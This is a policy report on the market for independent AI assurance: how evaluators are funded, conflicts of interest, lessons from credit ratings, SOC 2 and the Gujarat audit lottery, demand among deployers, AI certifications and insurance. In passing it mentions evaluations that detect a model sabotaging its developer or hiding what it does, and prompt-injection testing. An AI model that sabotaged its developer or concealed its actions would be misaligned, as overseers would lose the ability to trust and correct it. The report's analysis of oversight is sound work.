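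- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, about a fifth of them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the largest polluters made most of the cuts.

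The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report, and even what the assessed companies do. But the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the central pool and how much from the re-checks. A pooled fund for AI assessments without re-checks might be a much weaker reform.

AI also lacks some of the conditions that made Gujarat's audit lottery possible. An auditor can measure smoke against a legal limit, but two skilled evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a pool of largely interchangeable auditors, whereas an AI lottery might assign an expert in deceptive models to assess a biology risk. Gujarat's regulator could also require plants to let auditors in.

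The scheme would be easier to apply to deployers. If several hundred hospitals used AI to draft letters, a health regulator could assign auditors at random and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests, such as a count of invented drug doses. For frontier models, a fund could at least pay a second team to repeat the most important tests, without telling the first team which tests would be repeated.

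### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for ratings, but around 1970 the large American agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Published ratings were easy to copy, so investors had little reason to keep paying. AI evaluators that publish their findings have the same problem, because those who rely on the findings can read them without paying.

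*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. In the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to about Moody's level. The rise came mainly where S&P could expect larger fees or where the bonds were of lower quality, which suggests a conflict of interest. This pattern does not prove that S&P's earlier, lower ratings were more accurate.

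More recently, Efing and Hau found in *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015) that agencies gave better ratings to securities made from bundled loans when the issuer brought them more business. A few banks arranged many of these deals, so an agency that upset one of them could lose fees on a series of deals. A frontier evaluator is closer to this position than to that of an agency rating ordinary corporate debt, which has thousands of clients.

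More competition among AI evaluators may not raise standards, because new firms can compete by being more lenient as well as by being more careful. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, the third credit rating agency. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

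Covitz and Harrison (2003), however, found no sign in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* that agencies delayed downgrades to please issuers. They concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the incentive to do so. They studied corporate bonds, where DeAngelo's argument should work best. Together, these studies suggest that reputation restrains a client-paid assessor fairly well when it has many small clients, and much less well when a few clients bring most of the business.

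Credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether the bonds defaulted, a test that AI evaluations mostly lack, but the result can come too late. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). The rating agencies' models were also badly wrong about house prices, so the way the agencies were paid was not the only cause. If an evaluator misses a serious risk in a frontier model, the disaster may still never happen, so its absence would not show that the evaluation was good.

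### Who pays evaluators now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same outside organisations appeared repeatedly among the rest, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small set of donors, companies and governments supplied most of the known funding. These figures cover only what the organisations disclose, so there could be more financial ties than they show.

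Accenture is the clearest case of an assessor paid by the frontier AI developer it assesses. Anthropic pays it directly because, as Stanciuc reports, the pooled or government funding that Anthropic would prefer doesn't exist yet.

Accenture would easily pass the 15% test. Even if it received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, which is unlikely, that would be $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. But the two companies have much more business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced an Accenture practice built around Claude, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on the model. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

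A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps its own clients adopt. As a large customer, Accenture also has good reason to find faults before they reach its own work. But that means it assesses Claude partly as a user, and a company that buys Claude doesn't qualify as a third party on a strict reading of the definition of third-party assurance. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends on how one treats the rest of the partnership.

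METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is among its funders. It does accept access to models from developers, along with large amounts of free use, which it discloses. A developer that wanted to punish METR could not cut its pay, but could make its work more expensive or impossible by withdrawing free use or access.

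According to METR's *Updates*, donors made around $71 million in new commitments to it in the six months to August 2026. That is about twenty times what six basic audits would bring in at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range. The money funds research and incident investigations as well as assessments, and few other evaluators could expect to raise as much.

Nonprofits can also depend heavily on a single payer. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, on top of almost $12 million from the same source since March 2025. Epoch is a research group that builds AI tests, not an auditor, but an evaluator with one dominant donor would fail the 15% test as badly as one with a dominant client. A donor is less likely than a client to want a flattering report on a model, but it may still influence which questions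 get studied, or lose interest in the field.

Epoch has also had trouble over funding from a developer. In late 2024 OpenAI announced an impressive score on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to many of the problems, and later said that it should have been more open. An undisclosed payment like this can damage trust in a test even if the test is sound, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

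### Other ways to pay

Changing who pays helps less if the developer can still choose the assessor or keep it out. The main proposals differ on all of these points:

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can withhold access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Donations | Evaluator proposes, developer agrees | Donors | Developer |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Fund | Developers together | Developer, which can also stop contributing |
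| Compulsory levy | Public or industry body | Every covered developer | Developer, unless the law gives assessors a right of access |
| Government budget | Government | Taxpayers | Developer, unless the law gives assessors a right of access |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Any developer that stays out |

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for each leading company. Six companies would then provide $60 million to $300 million a year. The estimate is generous because it uses the companies' total capital spending, not just the part spent on general-purpose AI. At the same rate, the $102.5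 billion a year in model-development spending mentioned earlier would yield about $51 million, close to the cost of moderately deep audits at nine developers.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period. A developer that disliked a report could no longer punish its author by hiring someone else next year, but it could still threaten the fund. Six equal contributors would each provide 16.7% of the money, a share that fails the accountants' test, and tying contributions to spending would make the largest developer's share bigger. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, so the developers' own industry body would be closely involved from the start.

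A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving. American accounting has a precedent. Listed companies must help fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, though each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and note that even a small levy could pay for a much larger assessment industry. A levy that raised $6 million a year, the minimum cost of a second-level audit at all six accord signatories, would take less than a cent from every $100 spent on developing models.

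Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea followed an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The American brokerage firms that authority oversees also fund it, but they cannot quit if they want to keep dealing with the public, and a government regulator supervises it. An AI version without those two features would be much closer to a voluntary fund.

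Government funding is the cleanest way to end assessors' financial dependence on the companies they assess. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, including data, computing power and help with access. Such support would benefit small firms that cannot afford these resources before they win a contract. The paper also favoured enabling the government to evaluate systems itself, as a backstop. But government funding would make assessors dependent on one buyer that is exposed to political pressure, and the recent troubles of the American testing centre show how quickly such a buyer can change course. A government that wants its leading companies to beat foreign rivals may also not welcome bad news about them.

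The Federation of American Scientists combines several of these ideas in a proposed federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect an industry fee and assign auditors to audits. Private firms would still do the assessments, partly because the Federation expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies. Of the proposals here, this is the closest to the Gujarat scheme, since neutral assignment stops a developer from picking the most lenient firm. But joining would be voluntary, and the careless developers that most need an auditor they did not choose have the most reason to stay out, unless buyers or governments demand that they join.

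Neutral assignment can also penalize careful work, because if every accredited firm gets an equal share at a fixed fee, a firm that spends more on doing the work well earns less. Gujarat dealt with this by re-checking results and later by paying for accuracy. An AI clearinghouse would need something similar, such as planting known weaknesses in a test version of a model and seeing which auditors find them. It would also need a large enough pool of firms. If only three can do the work and two have recently worked for the developer, only one independent firm is left to assign.

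A new payer would change which firms can make a living from this work. Small specialists could win work with good test results, without having to seek business from a handful of developers or offer them other services. Large consultancies would lose some of the advantage of existing relationships. But suppliers would face a single powerful buyer, and a badly set fee could put them all out of business.

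Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, because there is too little evidence on how the alternatives would work in AI. They do want assessors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Developers could adopt these measures without waiting for a law. They could also sign three-year contracts and put the fees in escrow, so that an assessor that wrote a harsh report in the first year would still be paid in the second. The assessor would still need the developer to give it access, and would want the contract renewed when it ended.

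## How AI use in other sectors could widen the customer base

On the invented figures used earlier, a supplier with three frontier developers as clients would need 129 deployers paying $100,000 each to keep any one developer to 15% of its income. Far more potential customers than that exist. In October 2026, 56.8% of the businesses in Kharazian's Ramp data paid for AI, and Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spend $177 billion a year on using AI. Ramp's customers probably adopt new software faster than most businesses, so the share across the whole economy is likely to be lower, but even a small share of all businesses would outnumber the frontier developers many thousands of times.

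Most of these businesses have never paid anyone to check their AI, and many never will.

### From adoption to a sale

A supplier makes a sale only if all of the following are true:

1. A firm uses AI.
2. A failure would cost the firm or somebody else a good deal.
3. Someone, such as a customer or regulator, asks for proof that the system works properly.
4. The firm's own tests don't satisfy them.
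5. An outside supplier can do the work at a price the firm will pay.

A design studio that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails has little to lose from a mistake. The risk is greater for a lender that uses AI to sort loan applications, and its regulator may well ask questions, but an outside assurance firm won't get the work if the regulator accepts testing by the lender's own staff. A recruitment agency with four employees might need an independent assessment of its AI software but find that the assessment costs more than the software.

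Suppose 1,000,000 firms use AI and 5% of them have a high-stakes use. If 10% of those 50,000 firms buy outside work at $25,000 a year, suppliers have 5,000 customers:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $25,000 = $125 million a year.

The 10% combines the last three conditions. For example, it would be right if half of the high-stakes users faced a request for proof, internal evidence failed to satisfy 40% of those requests, and half of the remaining firms could afford an outside provider (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1). All of these numbers are invented, and changing the 10% alone would change the result a great deal.

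| Share of high-stakes users that buy outside work | Customers | Revenue a year | Suppliers the market could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | $25 million | 1 |
| 5% | 2,500 | $62.5 million | 4 |
| 10% | 5,000 | $125 million | 8 |
| 20% | 10,000 | $250 million | 16 |

The last column assumes that each supplier has the $6 million fixed cost from the earlier example and spends $15,000 to deliver each $25,000 job. Each customer then contributes $10,000 toward the fixed cost, so a supplier needs 600 customers to cover it.

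Wider AI adoption might not help assurance suppliers much. If another 200,000 firms start using AI but only to write marketing copy, the number of high-stakes users stays at 50,000 and the assurance market doesn't grow. A new rule or a change in what large buyers ask for could double the market even if no more firms adopt AI.

### Who asks for proof in each sector

| Sector | Who asks for proof | What organisations buy | What limits outside sales |
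|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Regulators, boards, corporate customers | Model validation, security reports, tests of vendors' software | Banks' own validation teams |
| Health | Hospital managers, clinicians, device regulators | Tests on local patient data, evidence for device approval | Reliance on vendors and hospital staff |
| Defence, security and policing | Commanders, ministries, courts | Accuracy and bias tests, trials in realistic conditions | Secrecy, slow purchasing, in-house teams |
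| Recruitment | Employers' lawyers, some lawmakers | Bias audits | Employers assume the vendor has checked |
| Business software | Corporate buyers' security staff | Security reports and certificates | One report can serve every customer |

Banks were checking statistical models long before chatbots existed. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve called for validation by people independent of a model's developers and users, but they could be bank employees. Finance therefore has plenty of demand for assurance, much of which banks meet themselves. Outside firms have a better chance of selling to the vendors that supply banks with software, because a bank cannot easily send its own staff to check every vendor.

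CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), a survey by a British government body, asked people in several industries to name their three most pressing barriers to AI assurance. Finance respondents gave high priority to regulatory uncertainty and to not knowing which techniques and standards existed. They ranked lack of demand lower than people in recruitment did. The survey came out just after ChatGPT's release and had few respondents from recruitment, so the comparison is dated and rough.

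Hospitals also do a lot of checking, though not always with outsiders. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey had predictive models, mostly from the vendor of their electronic records. Of these hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Those that hadn't could be customers for an outside supplier, but they already had the models, and evidently nobody had required a local test before they started using them.

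*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of demand in one sector, drawing on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Defence and security organisations have unusually strong reasons to want proof, since an error can cause deaths or lead to a wrongful conviction. They also want to know whether products do what vendors claim, which is a more commercial question than most safety evaluators ask.

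Whether an organisation buys outside assurance depends largely on its own expertise. British intelligence organisations adopted AI early, when there was hardly an outside market, and built their own assurance teams. They still use outside tools only for a few specialist tests. The police, with less expertise, outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which brought in a private company. The Ministry of Defence uses both in-house and outside assurance, and several interviewees called outside suppliers "critical" because the ministry lacks the staff to do everything itself.

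A new supplier would still struggle to get this work. It may need security clearances before it can see what the customer does, and a small firm may not survive the wait for a contract that might end after a pilot. Police organisations told Karner and colleagues that they tend to rehire the same few vetted companies. Some organisations prefer in-house work partly to avoid vetting anyone new. Defence is a large customer, but it probably suits established contractors better than young evaluation firms.

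Recruitment involves little secrecy, but many employers don't know they need to check the AI tools they use. CDEI found that recruiters usually buy these tools from vendors, have little AI expertise and may assume that the vendor has done the checks. No single British regulator is responsible for hiring software, so nobody is well placed to correct them. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators* says that AI developers rarely let outsiders examine their software for reliability or bias, so an employer that does want an independent check may not get one.

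### How questionnaires made SOC 2 common

Business software vendors already routinely buy one kind of independent assurance report. A company that buys payroll or cloud software hands its data to the vendor, so its security staff usually send the vendor a questionnaire first. Deloitte's *Third-party reporting proficiency with SOC 2+* notes that vendors often face hundreds of audit requests, questionnaires and requests for proposals every year, many of them with the same questions. If a vendor has 300 customers and spends 40 hours a year on each one's requests, that takes 12,000 hours of staff time. One outside report that answers most of the questions can save much of that time.

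For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

*Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020) studies SOC audits, which include SOC 2. In one example, Amazon's cloud business stores account balances for the bank Capital One. Capital One and its auditor need to know that Amazon protects these data, but Amazon cannot let every customer inspect its systems. Amazon therefore pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine the systems and write a report for all its corporate customers. One such audit covered 92 controls chosen by Amazon.

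No law explicitly requires a SOC audit, but a vendor without one can lose contracts. Schoenfeld found that among S&P 500 companies, these audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees. Because this is an association among very large companies, it is a poor guide to what a startup would pay. It does show that purchasing departments can create a substantial audit market without a law directly requiring the audits.

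Law did contribute indirectly, though. Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, traces SOC 2 back to SAS 70, a 1992 standard for auditing controls that could affect a customer's financial statements. Few people had reason to ask for security evidence under SAS 70 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in response to Enron and other scandals, led public companies to demand evidence about their vendors' controls. SAS 70 became the default, and companies began to use it as proof of security, which it was never meant to be. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 for that purpose in 2010.

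Cloud computing then brought in many more vendors, and software from firms such as Vanta and Drata made SOC 2 reports cheap enough for startups. PwC's *Demystifying SOC 2 reporting* describes how the reports spread from data centres to banks, asset managers and insurers. Eventually buyers asked for a SOC 2 report as a routine requirement, and having one no longer set a vendor apart.

This helped sales but not quality. The vendor still chooses the auditor and decides which systems the report covers, and Zeltser writes that auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy win repeat business. The AICPA has listed common failings and told peer reviewers to look at SOC work, but Zeltser knows of no firm that has been disciplined for a lax examination. An AI evaluator that hopes for a similar boom should expect similar customers, who have little reason to pay for a deeper test if they only need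 to meet a requirement.

### Whether AI certificates are following the same path

Two kinds of certificate could do for AI what SOC 2 did for security. One is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how it reviews them. Because the certificate covers management and not the AI system itself, a certified company can still sell a system that gives wrong answers. Accredited certification is quite new. The auditing firm Sensiba dates the first accreditation by ANAB, an American accreditation body, to September 2024.

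The AIUC-1 certification covers the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. An auditor examines the vendor's evidence once a year, while AIUC runs technical tests every quarter and issues the certificate.

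In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) calls it an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. Desai of Schellman calls it a promising step, although Schellman was AIUC-1's first accredited auditor and stands to gain from the offering.

The joint offering copies SOC 2's most useful commercial feature, which is that a vendor pays once and can show the result to every customer. Accountants who already visit a vendor for its SOC 2 report can also offer the AIUC-1 certificate at the same time. Specialist AI evaluators gain less, because only accounting firms can perform SOC audits, and AIUC does the technical testing itself.

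Software companies are starting to obtain AIUC-1 certificates. The accounting firm KPMG obtained one for its own AI agent and lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November that BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. According to KPMG, more than 250 security leaders from the thousand largest American companies have joined AIUC's consortium.

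None of this shows that buyers have begun to refuse vendors without a certificate. A vendor that announces it is the first in its category to be certified is using the certificate to stand out, as companies do before certification becomes routine. A security chief can join a consortium without changing their company's purchasing requirements. Zeltser advises vendors that the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 "would be buyers asking for it", and that early adopters may benefit even if no buyers ask. So far, AIUC-1 has produced a supply of reports as SOC 2 did, but no one has shown that buyers demand them in the same way.

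One weakness of AIUC-1 is that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, so a vendor with ten agents could certify only the safest. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent". Another weakness is that AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas outside bodies oversee the assessors for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also writes the rules, runs the tests and sells the related insurance. Its founders answer that insurance losses would hurt them if they certified a bad agent.

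SOC 2 may come to compete with AIUC-1 as well as complement it. The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). If the final version covered AI more fully, an ordinary SOC 2 report might satisfy some buyers who would otherwise want AIUC-1.

### What happened when laws required checks

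Lawmakers can require assurance where buyers don't ask for it. Many assurance suppliers interviewed for DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review by a forum of British regulators, said their customers bought mainly to protect their reputations. But they had noticed foreign laws becoming more important, especially the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias in hiring software. Both laws have since produced less work than suppliers might have hoped.

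Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign in American discrimination cases.

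In *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or had no duty under it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

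Enforcement did not make up for this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of violation, or $45,000 in a month, which is more than the $25,000 assessment in the invented example. But they give an employer little reason to buy an assessment if it expects never to be caught.

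The 18 employers may not each have bought their own audit, because the city's rules sometimes let several employers rely on one audit of a shared tool. A vendor can commission that audit and pass it to its customers.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Suppliers that told the DRCF in 2024 that they were prioritising the AI Act may therefore have hired staff for work that will arrive more than a year late.

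Once the duties apply, most of the listed uses will need no outside assessor. The company that makes a hiring or credit-scoring system can check it against the Act's requirements itself and declare that it complies. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, and so must many medical devices, which already go through outside assessment under product law. Makers that assess themselves may still hire consultants to prepare the paperwork, but this is first-party work under the ISO definition, so it doesn't give a hospital or job applicant independent evidence.

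Uncertainty about the rules can also deter firms from buying assurance voluntarily. CDEI found considerable reluctance to invest in assurance that might not fit future regulation. Each delay to the rules gives these firms another reason to wait.

### Thousands of customers, a few models

Two banks, a hospital and a recruitment agency may all build on the same Claude or GPT model. If each hired someone to test the model, much of the work would be the same, and one published assessment could replace part of each test.

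In the invented market, 5,000 deployers pay $25,000 each. Suppose $10,000 of that covers general tests of the underlying model. If deployers could rely on a published assessment for these tests, the price would fall to $15,000 and total revenue would fall from $125 million to $75 million. Assessing six leading models at $1 million each would add back only $6 million. The lower price should attract new customers, but even with that $6 million, suppliers would need about 7,900 deployers in total to get back to $125 million. The share of high-stakes users that buy would have to rise from 10% to almost 16%.

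It is also unclear who would pay for the shared assessment. If 5,000 deployers each got $1,000 of value from it, it would be worth $5 million in total, five times its cost. But each deployer does best to free-ride, letting the others pay and then reading the published result.

Software vendors bought SOC 2 reports themselves and recovered the cost from their customers. This worked because a vendor without a report could lose the sale. A frontier developer faces less pressure to buy assurance, since its customers choose mainly on capability and have few alternatives. Developers of open models have even less reason to pay, because they may earn almost nothing from the businesses that run their models.

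Each deployer, such as a hospital that links a general-purpose model to patient records, still has to test its own installation, however good the shared assessment is. A model that resists prompt injection in a general test may fail when a bank connects it to incoming email.

These tests also need repeating when the bank adds a tool or the developer changes the model, which could give suppliers regular income. But customers don't seem to value ongoing checks yet. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, even though failures by AI agents may go unnoticed without it.

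Assessors of deployed systems also face the same access problems as those in the frontier market. Suppliers told the DRCF that they had trouble examining systems their clients had bought from other developers. Some clients now write the assessor's access into their purchasing contracts. A large bank can probably get such a clause from a small software vendor, but would find it much harder to get one from OpenAI or Google.

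### Whether frontier skills suit a bank

A supplier that tests frontier models for catastrophic risk may have spent years learning how to measure how much a model could help someone make biological weapons, draw out hidden abilities or detect a model that sabotages its own developer. A bank is more likely to ask whether its chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate, shows one customer another's account or turns down applicants of one race more often than equally qualified applicants of another.

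Karner and colleagues found a version of this mismatch in British defence and security, where a public-sector focus group complained that assurance providers concentrate on frontier AI while the sector needs checks on a wider range of systems. This was only one focus group in one sector, but the complaint is believable because many high-stakes systems recognise faces, predict illness or score loans rather than work as chatbots. The methods for testing them come from statistics and the field in which each system is used.

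Some frontier skills carry over to other sectors. An evaluator that is good at prompt injection can attack a bank's customer-service agent much as it would attack a developer's new model. Experience with models that hide what they are doing may also become more useful as companies give agents more authority over money and records. Many large companies use Promptfoo, which suggests real interest in security testing of AI products. An evaluator of biological risks has much less to offer most of these companies.

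The supplier would also have to learn the customer's business. To test a lending system, for example, it must know which differences between applicants a lender may lawfully consider. Some suppliers told the DRCF that smaller assurance firms might lack the staff and skills for tailored work, while larger ones might lack expertise in niches such as facial recognition and hiring algorithms. That leaves an opening for specialists in one sector. A frontier evaluator would find it hard to serve many sectors with the same team, because each new sector needs its own experts, who add to the firm's fixed costs.

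### Why deployers buy so little

Partnership on AI, the nonprofit whose definition of assurance opened this account of the market, concludes that deployers buy much less independent assurance than would be worthwhile. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes demand to regulation, legal liability and market expectations. Pratt, who works there, summarises the barriers it found:

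- Regulators have not made clear what they expect.
- Many deployers don't know what independent assurance could do for them.
- Companies worry about exposing proprietary systems to an outsider.
- Few people understand the risks of the newest systems.

British evidence supports this. Karner and colleagues write that organisations with little knowledge of AI's risks may see assurance as a box-ticking exercise or assume that any system they buy has already been assured. Buyers also struggled to tell what different suppliers were offering, because "assurance" can mean anything from a narrow technical test to help with writing policies. This is the credence-good problem again, and it leads some organisations to adapt their own processes instead of choosing a supplier they can't judge.

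Partnership on AI expects demand for assurance to grow as its quality improves, but suppliers need customers before they can afford better staff and methods. It sees a similar circular problem with insurance, which might eventually lead more firms to buy assurance, but insurers first need better assurance to rely on.

In March 2026 the Partnership and the National Physical Laboratory held a workshop on assurance in Glasgow and asked attendees which policies would do most to raise demand. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through public registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents. The difference is about four people, so another audience could easily have reversed the order. Insurance and legal protection for companies with assured systems were less popular. The workshop also asked about gaps in the field, and 52% of attendees named low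 demand as one of the biggest.

The respondents were mostly assurance experts, researchers, policymakers and practitioners who had chosen to attend a summit on AI standards, and some would have profited from the legislation they favoured. Their answers are useful evidence of what the field believes would help it, but much weaker evidence of what would make a bank or hospital buy assurance.

Pratt argues that deployers care about risk and that demand is low because the field is immature. That is probably true of many deployers, but some may understand the risk and judge that a $25,000 assessment would prevent less than $25,000 of harm to themselves, particularly if a failure would mostly hurt job applicants or patients. Better information would not change their minds, but liability or an enforced legal duty might. Public incident reports would help distinguish the two groups, because deployers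 that had underestimated the risk should start buying assessments once they saw what similar failures had cost others.

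## Insurance and legal liability as reasons to buy assurance

Legal liability can make a deployer care about harm to other people, because a court may order it to pay for that harm. Insurance can then turn the deployer into a customer for assurance, in four steps:

1. A firm could face lawsuits if its AI harms someone.
2. It looks for insurance against those lawsuits.
3. The insurer can't tell how risky the firm's AI is.
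4. The insurer refuses cover without an assessment, or charges less to firms that have one.

Suppose two lenders use AI to sort loan applications, and one can expect $50,000 of claims a year while the other can expect $150,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each $100,000 to cover the claims, before adding its own costs. The lower-risk lender could buy an audit for $40,000. If the audit fully convinces the insurer, the premium falls to $50,000 and the lender comes out $10,000 ahead. If the insurer is only half convinced and charges $75,000, the lender loses $15,000.

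The audit can also reduce losses that the policy doesn't cover, such as the deductible on each claim. If fixing a fault that the auditor found cuts the lender's expected uninsured losses by $20,000, that saving and the smaller discount of $25,000 make the audit worth $45,000, which is more than its $40,000 price.

A small firm with a $10,000 premium would not recover the price of a $40,000 audit even if the audit made its insurance free. To get such firms to buy assurance, insurers would have to accept a much cheaper test or refuse cover without an audit. Refusal is the stronger incentive. If a firm needs insurance to win a contract that would earn it $200,000, and no insurer will cover it without an audit, it gains by paying $40,000 for one.

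These incentives depend on the firm expecting to pay for any harm. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) summarises a panel held by the British trade association techUK, which asked who is liable when an AI system harms a patient. It could be the hospital, the software vendor, the data provider or the clinician. A hospital that expects the vendor to pay has less reason to buy an audit. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives an example of the effect of clearer liability rules. American laws made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Other things also changed in those years, so insurers were probably not responsible for the whole decline.

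Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. An audit may help the firm show that it took care, but a report listing faults it never fixed would give the other side's lawyers strong evidence against it.

### What insurers do now

Ordinary business policies have often covered AI losses because they did not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these clauses, the broadest of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.

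Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval does not mean that insurers will use the exclusions. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO clauses told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

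An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to pay for an assessment of it. Exclusions could still help assurance suppliers indirectly, because a firm that notices it has lost cover may look for a specialist policy rather than bear the whole loss itself. But Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI, says many firms have lost cover without knowing it and most have not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in making the gap look large, but less reason to understate how many firms already buy these policies.

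Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes most of the specialist sellers. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) adds Harbor, a San Francisco startup. In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

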